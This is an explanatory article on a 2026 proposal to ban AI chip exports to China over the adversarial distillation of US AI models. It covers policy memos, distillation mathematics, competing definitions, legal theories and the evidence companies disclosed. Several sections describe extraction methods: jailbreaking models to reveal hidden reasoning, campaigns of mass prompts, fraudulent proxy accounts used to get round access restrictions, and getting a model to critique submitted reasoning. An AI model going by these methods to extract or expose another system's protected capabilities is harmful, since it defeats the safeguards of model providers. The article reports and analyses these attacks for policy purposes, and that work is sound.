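# The 2026 call to ban AI chip exports to China over the copying of US AI models

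## The letter, the White House memo and the argument between them

On Monday 27 April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, asked the White House to bar exports of advanced computer chips that could help China copy American AI systems. Eric Gastfriend, ARI's executive director, signed the letter to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Four days earlier, in a memo to federal agencies, Kratsios had accused foreign entities, most of them in China, of copying US models on an industrial scale by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. He promised help for US companies and unspecified consequences for the copiers. He did not propose a limit on chip exports, and Gastfriend wanted him to add one.

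The public knows the letter's text only through a report by Nextgov/FCW, a federal technology news outlet that saw it first. Defense One ran the same report as *Experts call for halt of AI chip exports to China*. Gastfriend's central claim is that China cannot effectively replicate capabilities taken from US AI tools without cutting-edge chips. He therefore argues that a government serious about stopping adversaries from appropriating American capabilities must be just as serious about restricting "the computational infrastructure that enables adversarial distillation". *Adversarial distillation* is the government's term for distillation at scale through access that the copied model's owner has not authorised. Gastfriend adds that the same hardware can later be used to train new models on the copied answers and to deploy those models. The chip most in the news was the H200, made by the US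 company Nvidia. The administration had approved limited sales of it to China earlier in the year, but none had yet arrived.

### The technical terms

A *model*, in this dispute, is a program that answers requests in text or computer code. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which no programmer sets by hand. It reads and writes *tokens*, units of text that are often a word or part of one. It produces an answer one token at a time, adding each to the text so far before producing the next, until the answer is complete.

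*Training* is the process that sets the numbers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides it into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of data, including much of the public internet. In post-training, developers refine the model by having it imitate high-quality solutions and rewarding it for solving difficult problems. *Inference* is running a trained model to answer queries.

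Training and inference both use *compute*, or computing power, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations or in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Developers use most of the compute for training before anyone can use the model. Inference uses compute for every answer, so the total grows with the number of users and the length of what the model writes. Developers want thousands of advanced AI chips such as the H200 because each one performs many arithmetic operations at once.

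Most customers of the leading US models use them through an *API* (application programming interface), without getting a copy of the model. Their software sends queries to the provider, which runs inference on its own chips and sends back tokens. Some developers instead release *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

An *export control* is a rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods to listed places or buyers. If officials refuse every licence, the rule amounts to a ban. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Amo (2026), members of Congress who opposed the H200 sales said such controls are meant to preserve US military and technological superiority. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for chips, not OSTP. Gastfriend was therefore writing to an official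 who could argue for a ban inside the administration but could not impose one.

### What Kratsios wrote, and what he left out

Kratsios's memo, "Memorandum on Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models", is listed as NSTM-4 among the National Science and Technology Memoranda that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy publishes. Kratsios addressed it to the heads of executive departments and agencies on 23 April 2026, and it took effect immediately, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). It set policy for the government's own conduct and did not penalise anyone.

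The memo gives more detail about the copiers' methods than about who they are. New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026), a wire report, quotes it at length. Kratsios writes that the US government "has information indicating" that the campaigns are deliberate and coordinated, and that the copiers use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to hide their identity and *jailbreaking*, which means wording requests to get past a model's restrictions. He named no company, as Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) pointed out, although Anthropic and OpenAI had named several Chinese developers in February. He also did not publish the information he referred to. His memo adds some weight to the companies' accusations because officials have sources that companies lack, but it gives outsiders no way to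 check them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), an article that favours sanctions on the Chinese developers, concedes that the debate has so far rested on disclosures by the companies whose models were targeted.

Kratsios then made four commitments on the administration's behalf:

- to share information with US AI companies about foreign attempts at unauthorised distillation, including the tactics and the actors;
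- to enable those companies to coordinate better against the campaigns;
- to develop with industry the best practices for detecting, limiting and repairing the damage, and to build stronger defences;
- to "explore a range of measures" that would hold foreign actors accountable.

The promise of accountability is the only one in the White House memo that applies to anyone outside the United States, and it is also the vaguest. Just Security's contributor sees an advantage in this, because an administration that can choose whether to punish has something to bargain with. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats the vagueness as a defect, because Kratsios specified neither the legal powers the government would use nor any plan for enforcement.

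A chip ban could in principle be a way to hold copiers accountable, but it would be an awkward one because it would apply to every buyer in China, including firms that have copied nothing. Paul Nakasone, the retired general who once led the National Security Agency, told reporters that the administration might consider export controls in response to the copying, along with diplomatic protests and other technology restrictions. But Gastfriend's argument makes more sense as a case for denying copiers the chips they need, even if other buyers lose access too.

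The memo also defends distillation. Kratsios called the technique a "vital part" of the AI industry, as MeriTalk reported, because developers use it to make smaller and cheaper models. He objected to extraction that is unauthorised and aimed at undermining American research. In July 2026, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he again praised legitimate distillation in the same week that the administration accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's Fable model. On this view, the wrong lies in how the copier gets access to the model, not in the technique itself. That raises a difficulty for any remedy that works through hardware, because the same chips can train a model on stolen answers or on honestly acquired data. An export rule can select by buyer, destination or chip power, but not by where the training data came from.

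Despite the alarm in the rest of the memo, Kratsios also conceded that models produced by these campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He wrote that they let foreign developers release products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", which are standard tests of a model's ability, at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* highlighted his warning, near the end of the memo, that developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their own models. If copies only look good on tests, they do less harm to the United States, and the case for a drastic remedy is weaker. Yet a somewhat worse but much cheaper product can still take customers from the original. Kratsios also worried that copiers can strip out the original's security protocols and the mechanisms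 meant to keep its answers neutral and truthful, as Asia Times reported. That risk does not depend on the copy matching the original's performance, and a mediocre copy without safeguards may be more dangerous than a better model that has them.

Kratsios wrote little about chips in the White House memo, but he did restate the administration's wish to spread hardware aligned with US standards around the world through its programme for promoting AI exports, which is a policy for selling more. The IAPS memo criticises him for addressing neither the link between distillation and chip export controls nor the possibility that copiers rent US chips in other countries. It asks the Commerce Department to consider the risk that chips could support distillation when it sets its position on chip exports. This is a milder request than ARI's, as Gastfriend asked for a ban.

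Gastfriend's request was consistent with Kratsios's stated opinions. In a public talk in July 2025, Kratsios had said that the "highest end of semiconductors" should fall under export controls, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House tech director breaks down plan to balance AI national security* (2025), though he also wanted the world to use American technology. The White House's AI Action Plan of the same month, which Kratsios invoked in the memo, called for denying advanced AI compute to foreign adversaries. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, notes this in a piece for the Hudson Institute and adds that the administration has yet to carry it out. The approval of H200 sales was therefore already at odds with declared policy, and Gastfriend's letter challenged that inconsistency.

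One explanation for the omission is that President Trump was due in Beijing in mid-May for a summit with President Xi Jinping, where chip controls and the theft of intellectual property were both expected subjects. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that Trump might not want to upset relations before the trip (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Chan was speaking of a bill in Congress to punish copying, but the same caution would apply to chips.

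China gave the administration little credit for restraint. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the claims groundless. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memo as part of a new round of technology controls in the name of distillation, and attributes it to American unease over Chinese progress, especially in open-source models.

### ARI and its earlier letters on chips

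ARI's president is Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who later served as Under Secretary of the Army and in a senior post at the Pentagon. Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, runs the organisation day to day as executive director. In 2025 Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First Action, a separate group that campaigns for AI safeguards and for export controls on AI chips.

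The group has also proposed a burden on the US companies whose models a ban would protect, so it does not simply speak for them. In May 2026 it advised the White House on how to review the most capable models before they do harm, and recommended that reviewers select whole developers for scrutiny instead of individual models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

ARI's interest in chips is older than its interest in copying. Carson first wrote to the Commerce Department about Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to stay below the thresholds of the export rules, in April 2025. Chinese technology firms had ordered $16 billion worth, and Carson (2025) asked the department to restrict the chip before Nvidia could fill the rush of orders. In the accompanying statement, which appears in MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports*, Carson called access to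 advanced chips the bottleneck on China's AI development, and ARI added that a restriction would give Washington leverage in its trade dispute with Beijing. Four days after the letter, the department confirmed that H20 exports would need a licence. Gastfriend praised the decision (MacKenzie), though it came too soon after the letter for the letter to deserve much credit.

The administration reversed itself that summer. On 28 July 2025 Carson and 19 others, many of them former national security officials, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask for the restriction back. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) rests on four grounds:

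- The H20 is a powerful chip for inference, better at it than the H100, which the administration already kept from China, and recent gains in AI had come largely from spending more compute on inference.
- Chips are scarce. The H20 uses many of the same components and factories as the newer Blackwell chips that US companies were struggling to buy, so that each one sent to China costs American developers something.
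- China's military would use the chips and the models that ran on them, whoever the nominal buyer was.
- A reversal would weaken export controls as a tool of foreign policy, by confusing allies and by encouraging China and other countries to seek concessions.

Copying is not among them. ARI could have used it, because David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had already said in early 2025 that there was substantial evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. Copying was also not part of ARI's case that autumn for the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would make chip sellers serve American customers before buyers in countries of concern. As MacKenzie sets it out in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, the argument was that US developers needed the chips themselves.

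So the request stayed much the same while the reasons for it changed. An organisation may find a new and better argument for an old position, so this does not count against the 2026 reasoning, but it does raise the question of what the copying adds. People already persuaded by the military argument will want the ban whether or not anyone distils US models. For everyone else, the April 2026 letter has to show that copying makes a chip in Chinese hands more valuable, or more harmful, than it would otherwise be.

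### The argument in five premises

The published passages of the letter are short and leave much of the argument unstated. A fuller version follows.

Premise 1: Chinese developers copy US models at scale.

Premise 2: The copying gives them valuable capabilities.

Premise 3: They need advanced chips to copy, to train models on what they have copied, and to deploy those models.

Premise 4: A US export ban would deny them those chips.

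Premise 5: The denial would slow them down at an acceptable cost.

Conclusion: The United States should bar exports of advanced AI chips to China.

Gastfriend treats the copying as established, based on Kratsios's memo. He only partly states that it yields valuable capabilities. He writes of adversaries "appropriating the capabilities" of US frontier models (the most capable of their time), which implies that the capabilities are transferred, but he does not say how large the gain is, and Kratsios's concession about performance leaves the size open. The need for chips is the only premise he states explicitly, and he adds it himself rather than taking it from the memo.

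This argument contains three claims, about training, deployment and copying. Training and deployment obviously take compute. The claim about copying is weaker, because a developer who queries a US model through an API is using the provider's chips. The CNAS paper, which regards adversarial distillation as a serious threat, says that the copier generates data on American infrastructure and saves its own limited compute for other work. If so, a shortage of chips in China would do little to stop developers there from querying US models, and a ban would have to hinder them afterwards, when they try to use the answers.

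Gastfriend's argument assumes, without saying so, that a ban would keep the chips from Chinese developers. The CNAS paper says these developers already try to make up for their shortage of computing power with smuggled chips, remote use of hardware abroad and chips made in China. A ban on lawful exports would not by itself close any of these routes.

The last premise, also unstated, concerns whether a ban would slow Chinese developers and what it would cost the United States. The Nextgov/FCW report gives its own judgement that limits on chips could slow the developers but probably would not halt them. The published passages don't discuss the cost. ARI's 2025 letters suggest it would be small if American buyers are waiting for every chip that Nvidia can make, but Gastfriend would have to show that buyers were still waiting in 2026.

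A deeper disagreement, over how chips relate to copying, divides people on the same side. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, told a hearing on 16 April that Chinese developers steal from American models because they lack the chips to develop their own. If copying is a substitute for chips, as he suggests, a stricter ban gives Chinese developers more reason to copy. Gastfriend sees chips as an ingredient of copying, so a stricter ban leaves developers less able to benefit from it. Both may be right. A company short of chips might copy to save on research, then need chips to train on what it has obtained. A ban would then both encourage copying and make it less useful, and its value as a remedy for copying would depend on which effect was stronger.

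Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A ban would then do some good without doing too much harm, but a less harmful measure might do as much good. Gastfriend wants the government to be "equally serious" about a ban and the defences that Kratsios promised, so the comparison that matters for his case is between those defences alone and those defences plus a ban.

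## What distillation is and when it counts as illicit copying

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. Kratsios objected only to some distillation, so the premise that Chinese developers copy US models depends partly on which distillation counts as illicit. The technique began inside a single company and did not involve copying another company's model.

### The original method

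*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes how to train a small neural network to reproduce the predictions of a very large one, or the averaged predictions of a group of networks. The three Google researchers wanted to make accurate models cheaper to run, since a very large network or a group of networks may be too slow to serve many users.

Their networks sorted images and sounds into classes. Such a network gives each possible answer a score, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A language model does the same for every token in its vocabulary each time it chooses the next one. If zᵢ is the score of answer i, its probability is

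qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the *temperature*, is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

In ordinary training, a network learns only which answer is correct. A trained teacher model provides more information because it also assigns a probability to each wrong answer. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The ratios between these probabilities show how the teacher generalises, but the probabilities themselves are often too small to affect the student's training. Developers can increase them by raising the temperature of both models during training, then return the student to a temperature of 1 afterwards.

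Suppose a vocabulary has only three words and both models must complete "She poured the tea into a". The scores below are invented.

| Next word | Teacher's score | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 2 | Student's score | Student at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 5 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 2 | 42.2% |
| mug | 3 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 2 | 42.2% |
| shoe | −1 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 0 | 15.5% |

Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how far the student is from its target. Here the loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where p are the teacher's probabilities and q the student's, both at T = 2. The loss is 0.897, and its lowest possible value is 0.714, when the student matches the teacher exactly. That minimum is above zero because the teacher gives probability to more than one answer. Each training step moves the student's scores in proportion to (pᵢ − qᵢ) / T, which raises "cup" by 0.142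 units and lowers "mug" by 0.081 and "shoe" by 0.060.

Where developers know the correct answer, they can add the ordinary loss, which is −ln of the probability that the student gives that answer at T = 1. The student gives "cup" 46.8%, so this part is 0.759. The combined loss is

L = α · T² · L(soft) + (1 − α) · L(hard)

With α = 0.9 it comes to 3.31. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when they gave the correct answers much less weight than the teacher's probabilities. A higher temperature shrinks the soft part's effect on the scores by a factor of roughly T², so multiplying the soft part by T² keeps the balance between the two parts roughly the same when the temperature changes.

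Distillation worked well on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its resulting bias against 3s, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

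### What a customer of an API can copy

All of this assumes that the developer can read the teacher's probabilities. A customer who reaches a model through an API usually sees only text, and must train the student on that. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the loss is

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The student goes through the answer token by token, and its loss falls as it gives a higher probability to what the teacher wrote. Developers use the same formula to train models to imitate solutions written by people. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, accordingly describes one common use of distillation today as making synthetic training data. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board.

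A student trained only on the teacher's text doesn't see how the teacher ranked the alternatives. If the teacher writes "cup", nothing in the text shows that "mug" would have done nearly as well and "shoe" would not. A customer could in principle estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times. In a hundred answers, about 88 would be "cup" and 12 "mug", but "shoe" would turn up only about once in 460. A real answer has hundreds of positions, each with many thousands of possible tokens, so estimating the probabilities this way would take a great many queries. Hinton and colleagues point out that the teacher's probabilities carry much more information per example, so a student can often learn from them with far less data than a copier limited to text would need.

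The customer also cannot see much of the teacher's reasoning. Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, but US developers often hide these steps or show only a summary. Text still has some advantages for copying. The two models do not need to share a vocabulary, and a student model learns much more from a full solution to a hard problem than from a single label on a picture.

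### Four uses of a teacher's answers

CNAS distinguishes four things a developer can do with a stronger model's outputs. The most direct is to generate synthetic data, which means prompting the stronger model for a wide range of tasks, scenarios and actions and training the developer's own model on the results. This appeals to developers because the internet is finite and they cannot access most proprietary datasets. They can also choose prompts that target the skills they want their model to acquire.

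Reasoning traces, or *chains of thought*, are the intermediate steps just described, and a student can learn from them during pre-training or later imitation. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, describes several ways to extract this reasoning in *Issue Brief: Adversarial Distillation*. A copier may ask for the reasoning along with the answer, or submit its own chain and have the teacher criticise and improve it. The corrections reveal something about how the teacher approaches a problem, even if the teacher's own reasoning stays hidden.

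Data cleaning is a less obvious case. The copier uses the teacher to pick out duplicates, junk and subtle reasoning mistakes from an existing dataset. The student may then train on data that contains no text written by the teacher.

The last use is in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for solving problems. A copier can use the teacher to judge which of the student's attempts succeeded. CNAS notes that checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes little ability, but judging whether a program translated into another programming language still does everything it did before takes a very capable model.

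Cleaning and grading stretch the definition of distillation, since the student doesn't imitate anything the teacher wrote. They still transfer the teacher's judgement, and a developer who first had to build an equally good judge would save little. But they make it harder to measure copying by the number of answers taken, because a grade may be only one token long and still be more useful to the student than a page of prose.

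### Theft of weights, and ordinary use

Stealing a model's weights means taking the model itself. Toner describes the weights as a file of perhaps several terabytes, which would give a thief all the model's capabilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. The thief could also modify the model at will. A distiller gets only the model's answers and needs a model of his own to train on them. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development, but in Toner's view it cannot be used to steal a whole model.

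For the same reason, the security measures that protect weights do little against distillation. Someone copying a model this way doesn't need to break into a server or bribe an employee, because anyone with an account can ask the model questions.

Illicit distillation is harder to distinguish from ordinary use. A company that asks a model to grade its trainees' code sends much the same query as one that wants grades for training a student model. The difference is in how the company later uses the answer, which the provider cannot see. According to the Frontier Model Forum, every method on its list also has benign uses. Some customers distil with permission, and CNAS notes that OpenAI sells tools for the purpose. Toner adds that academics routinely distil commercial models in their research and that people in the field largely accept this, as long as the academics are not building a competing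 product.

### Four definitions of the illicit kind

Everyone in the debate therefore needs a further test of what counts as illicit. The four most influential definitions combine access, intent, scale and nationality in different ways.

| Definition | Access | Intent | Scale | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Unauthorised and surreptitious | To undermine US research | Industrial | Foreign copiers, US models |
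| H.R. 8283 | Evasion of controls, false credentials or breach of terms | To build or improve another model | No minimum | US-owned models; penalties for foreigners only |
| Frontier Model Forum | Often covert or in breach of terms | Malicious | No minimum | Any |
| CNAS | Unauthorised, including breach of contract | To develop models for a foreign adversary | "At scale", without a number | Copying for a foreign adversary, US models |

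In NSTM-4, Kratsios emphasizes size and concealment, referring to "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns" (quoted in Asia Times). The White House's later *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to help companies guard against "malicious distillation attacks" but does not include that phrase in its list of definitions.

H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), is the most exact of the four. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also get round the owner's access controls, rely on false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such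 as the volume and pattern of queries, coordinated accounts, or timing that fits the development of another model.

The bill deals with nationality separately, in its definition of the "entity of concern" that can be penalized. CNAS describes this as an entity linked to a country of concern, meaning China, Russia and any others that the government designates. But the bill's text also covers any foreign person or entity that conducts a model extraction attack, so a British or Japanese company could become one simply by distilling.

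The bill is not law. Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered it again in June as an amendment to a larger bill, with the same definition of an attack (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026)). In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging lawmakers to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. By then, members of both parties had proposed a separate bill to develop federal guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026)).

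The Frontier Model Forum calls distillation authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive open-source licence, and adversarial when "malicious actors" use it to reproduce a model's capabilities, perhaps without its safety measures. Many cases fit neither category, including distillation by academics. IAPS also uses intent to draw the line, but defines it more precisely as the intent to extract capabilities in breach of the provider's terms.

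### Hard cases

A Chinese company might open an account in its own name from a permitted country, pay its bills, and train a competing model on the answers although the terms forbid it. Under H.R. 8283 this would be an attack, even if the company took only a few thousand answers. CNAS would also consider the access unauthorised, because it breaches contractual limits, but its definition covers only copying at scale. Kratsios's wording fits the case poorly, because the company does nothing surreptitious.

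Michelle Lopes Maldonado, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, thinks the bill is wrong to rely on terms of service (*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, 2026). These are private contracts that differ between providers and change often, so a company could alter what counts as a national security offence by changing its terms. She would instead require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. That test would not cover the customer who acts openly, or a foreign academic who distils a small model in breach of the terms. The bill as written would class the academic as an attacker even if providers usually tolerate such work, because it exempts only training that complies with the terms or has the owner's permission. Maldonado's test seems better for sanctions, although a company with lawful accounts could then extract a great deal over time.

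*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against Sam Altman that his US company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to each other. If xAI broke OpenAI's terms, its conduct would meet the bill's definition of an attack, but it would face no penalty because the bill penalizes only entities of concern, which must be foreign. CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation would not cover xAI's conduct. Only the Frontier Model Forum's definition could treat American and Chinese firms alike, if someone could establish malice.

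This fits poorly with calling the copying theft, since theft doesn't usually depend on the thief's nationality. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* gives a reasonable answer, which is that the government's interest is in keeping US capabilities out of the Chinese military, regardless of who behaved well in commerce. But then the objection is to who ends up with the capability, and the method of copying matters mainly as a way for them to get it.

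A third developer, also Chinese, never uses a US model but trains on the answers of a Chinese open-weight model whose maker had distilled an American one. None of the four definitions clearly covers this. The bill requires a closed model with an American owner, CNAS requires unauthorised access to a US system or its supporting infrastructure, and the Frontier Model Forum would call the distillation authorised if the open model's licence allows it. Yet capability from the American model still reaches the third developer, and CNAS counts this onward spread among the chief harms of the original copying. Just Security's contributor concedes that controls aimed at particular entities cannot easily prevent such spread. A general limit on chips has an advantage over rules about access in this case, because it would affect the second copier as much as the first.

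A developer may also copy without meaning to. People post chatbot answers all over the web, and some of them end up in the web pages a developer collects for pre-training. The loss on those passages has the same form as in deliberate distillation, so the student becomes a little more like the teacher. No definition makes this illicit, because the developer has not queried the teacher, evaded anything or tried to copy it. But because it happens, a model that sounds like another is not, on that basis alone, proof of a distillation campaign.

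### Whether it is theft in law

Under US law, whether distillation is illicit depends on which part of the conduct is at issue. Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim. Toner reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the copying they detected violated their terms of service. But a breach of contract is a private wrong, and Sokhansanj objects that if every breach of a website's terms were theft, the concept of theft would have no limit.

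Copyright gives the companies very little protection. Distillation does not copy a model's software, and US law protects AI-generated text only where a human contributed enough of the authorship. Sokhansanj also rejects patent claims, because distilling a model does not in itself use a patented method.

Trade secret law is more contested. It protects information that the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, but a provider sells its model's ordinary answers to anyone with an account. The companies' best reply is that the combined answers from mass querying through false accounts reveal information no ordinary customer could learn. They can point to *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a claim proceed over the mass scraping of insurance quotes that were individually public. Sokhansanj thinks that case marks the outer limit of trade secret protection,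 because it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. IAPS, which favours sanctions under a trade secret statute, admits that its reading of the statute would be novel. Toner thinks a claim may be possible where distillation lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data.

The dispute depends partly on whether copiers have obtained the models' full hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj accepts that this would change the case but finds no evidence that it has happened. CNAS says that prompts can trick US models into revealing their chains of thought, and Kratsios wrote that the copiers use jailbreaking to expose proprietary information. If copiers did obtain the hidden reasoning, the trade secret claim is much stronger than Sokhansanj allows. Neither an attempt nor a plausible chain of reasoning that the model generated on request would show that they did.

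Computer fraud law looks more promising. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their access merely by using it for an improper purpose. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover a paying customer who breaks the provider's terms, but it probably does cover a copier who returns under false names after being banned. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' credentials to obtain protected records from a public website. CNAS adds that using false credentials may also be wire fraud.

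Sokhansanj opposes new property rights in model outputs and Just Security's contributor wants sanctions, but both regard the fraudulent access as a better legal target than the copying itself. Targeting access is also safer for the US companies, which trained their own models on text scraped from the web, perhaps sometimes against the sites' terms, and are still defending copyright suits over it. A rule that made it theft to learn from another party's text without permission could well apply to them too.

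Maldonado doubts that existing law is enough against coordinated, state-linked campaigns, and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies has asked Congress to criminalise intentional distillation that breaches terms of service. Export controls do not require such a law. BIS can put a foreign firm on its Entity List if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the firm is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. Sellers then need a licence to supply the firm with controlled US goods. A chip rule for the whole of China would not require a finding against any particular firm. Gastfriend's case can therefore hold even if a court refuses to call distillation theft, provided that the copying took place and did some harm.

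## Evidence that Chinese developers copied US models

To show that a Chinese developer copied a US model, an accuser has to establish that someone collected the model's answers in bulk, that the developer was responsible, and that the developer trained its own model on those answers. A US provider can see the bulk collection in its own records and can often infer who was responsible from payments, network addresses and the wording of the requests, but it can rarely see the training. Most of the public evidence comes from providers, so it is stronger on the collection than on the training.

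### What the US companies disclosed in February 2026

OpenAI and Google both made their charges on 12 February, OpenAI in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting for Reuters, OpenAI said it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" that were developing ways around its access restrictions. Reuters' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* also reports OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of US models for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond. OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after the release of R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in early 2025 (Taipei Times, 2026). The passages Reuters quoted do not include a count of requests or an explanation of how OpenAI tied the accounts to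 DeepSeek's staff.

Google reported an apparent attempt to copy its Gemini model's reasoning but did not say who was behind it. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. The group's analysts inferred from the breadth of the questions that somebody wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English. They say Google's systems detected the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning, so the attempt may largely have failed. The analysts attribute such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, and report none by the state-backed hacking groups they track. They also name several China-based groups that used Gemini to prepare cyberattacks. Google was evidently willing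 to name China where it thought the evidence allowed, so diplomacy is a poor explanation for why it did not say who sent the 100,000 prompts.

Later accounts overstate how specific Google's findings are. Toner told the Senate that all three companies had detected distillation by Chinese firms. CNAS notes in one passage that Google identified no particular actors, but in another it counts Google among the companies that attributed campaigns to particular Chinese entities with high confidence. Google's findings are good evidence of large-scale attempts to copy US models, but they are not evidence against any Chinese developer.

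Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, makes the fullest case. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and says the developers used resellers who spread the requests over many false accounts and several cloud services. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

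Anthropic says it identified each developer with high confidence from network addresses, the technical data attached to requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

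Such facts could show that employees used Claude without showing that their employers were copying it, since programmers in China have ordinary reasons to want a good model they cannot buy. The content of the requests is better evidence of purpose. Users of DeepSeek's accounts had Claude grade answers against set criteria, as a developer copying Claude would for reinforcement learning. They also asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. A developer that must keep its own chatbot within Chinese rules has an obvious use for such material, and it is hard to think of another customer who would want it in bulk.

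Anthropic's count of distillation requests is less certain than its identification of the developers behind them. It reports that one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, but it does not explain how it separated the two when counting. Anthropic wrote that it was making the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but it only described the evidence and did not publish account records, network addresses or real requests. The one prompt it published was written to resemble those it had seen.

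### The House Select Committee's report

The House Select Committee on China released *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) on 16 April, a week before Kratsios issued his memo. Its evidence of copying comes mainly from the three February disclosures and the committee's own 2025 investigation of DeepSeek. In that investigation, the committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used "unlawful" distillation to create R1 from OpenAI's models, as quoted by Mahmood (2026), a witness from the America First Policy Institute, in testimony to the committee. By 2026 the committee was describing the same conduct as a violation of the companies' terms of service. The committee also notes that it uses "steal" in a broad strategic sense, which includes some conduct that existing law may not cover.

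The earlier judgement also depended partly on OpenAI, which had told the committee that R1 displayed "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" consistent with OpenAI's models. Outsiders can test this because DeepSeek published R1's weights, but a match would be weak evidence of copying, since R1 could have picked up such patterns from chatbot text on the web.

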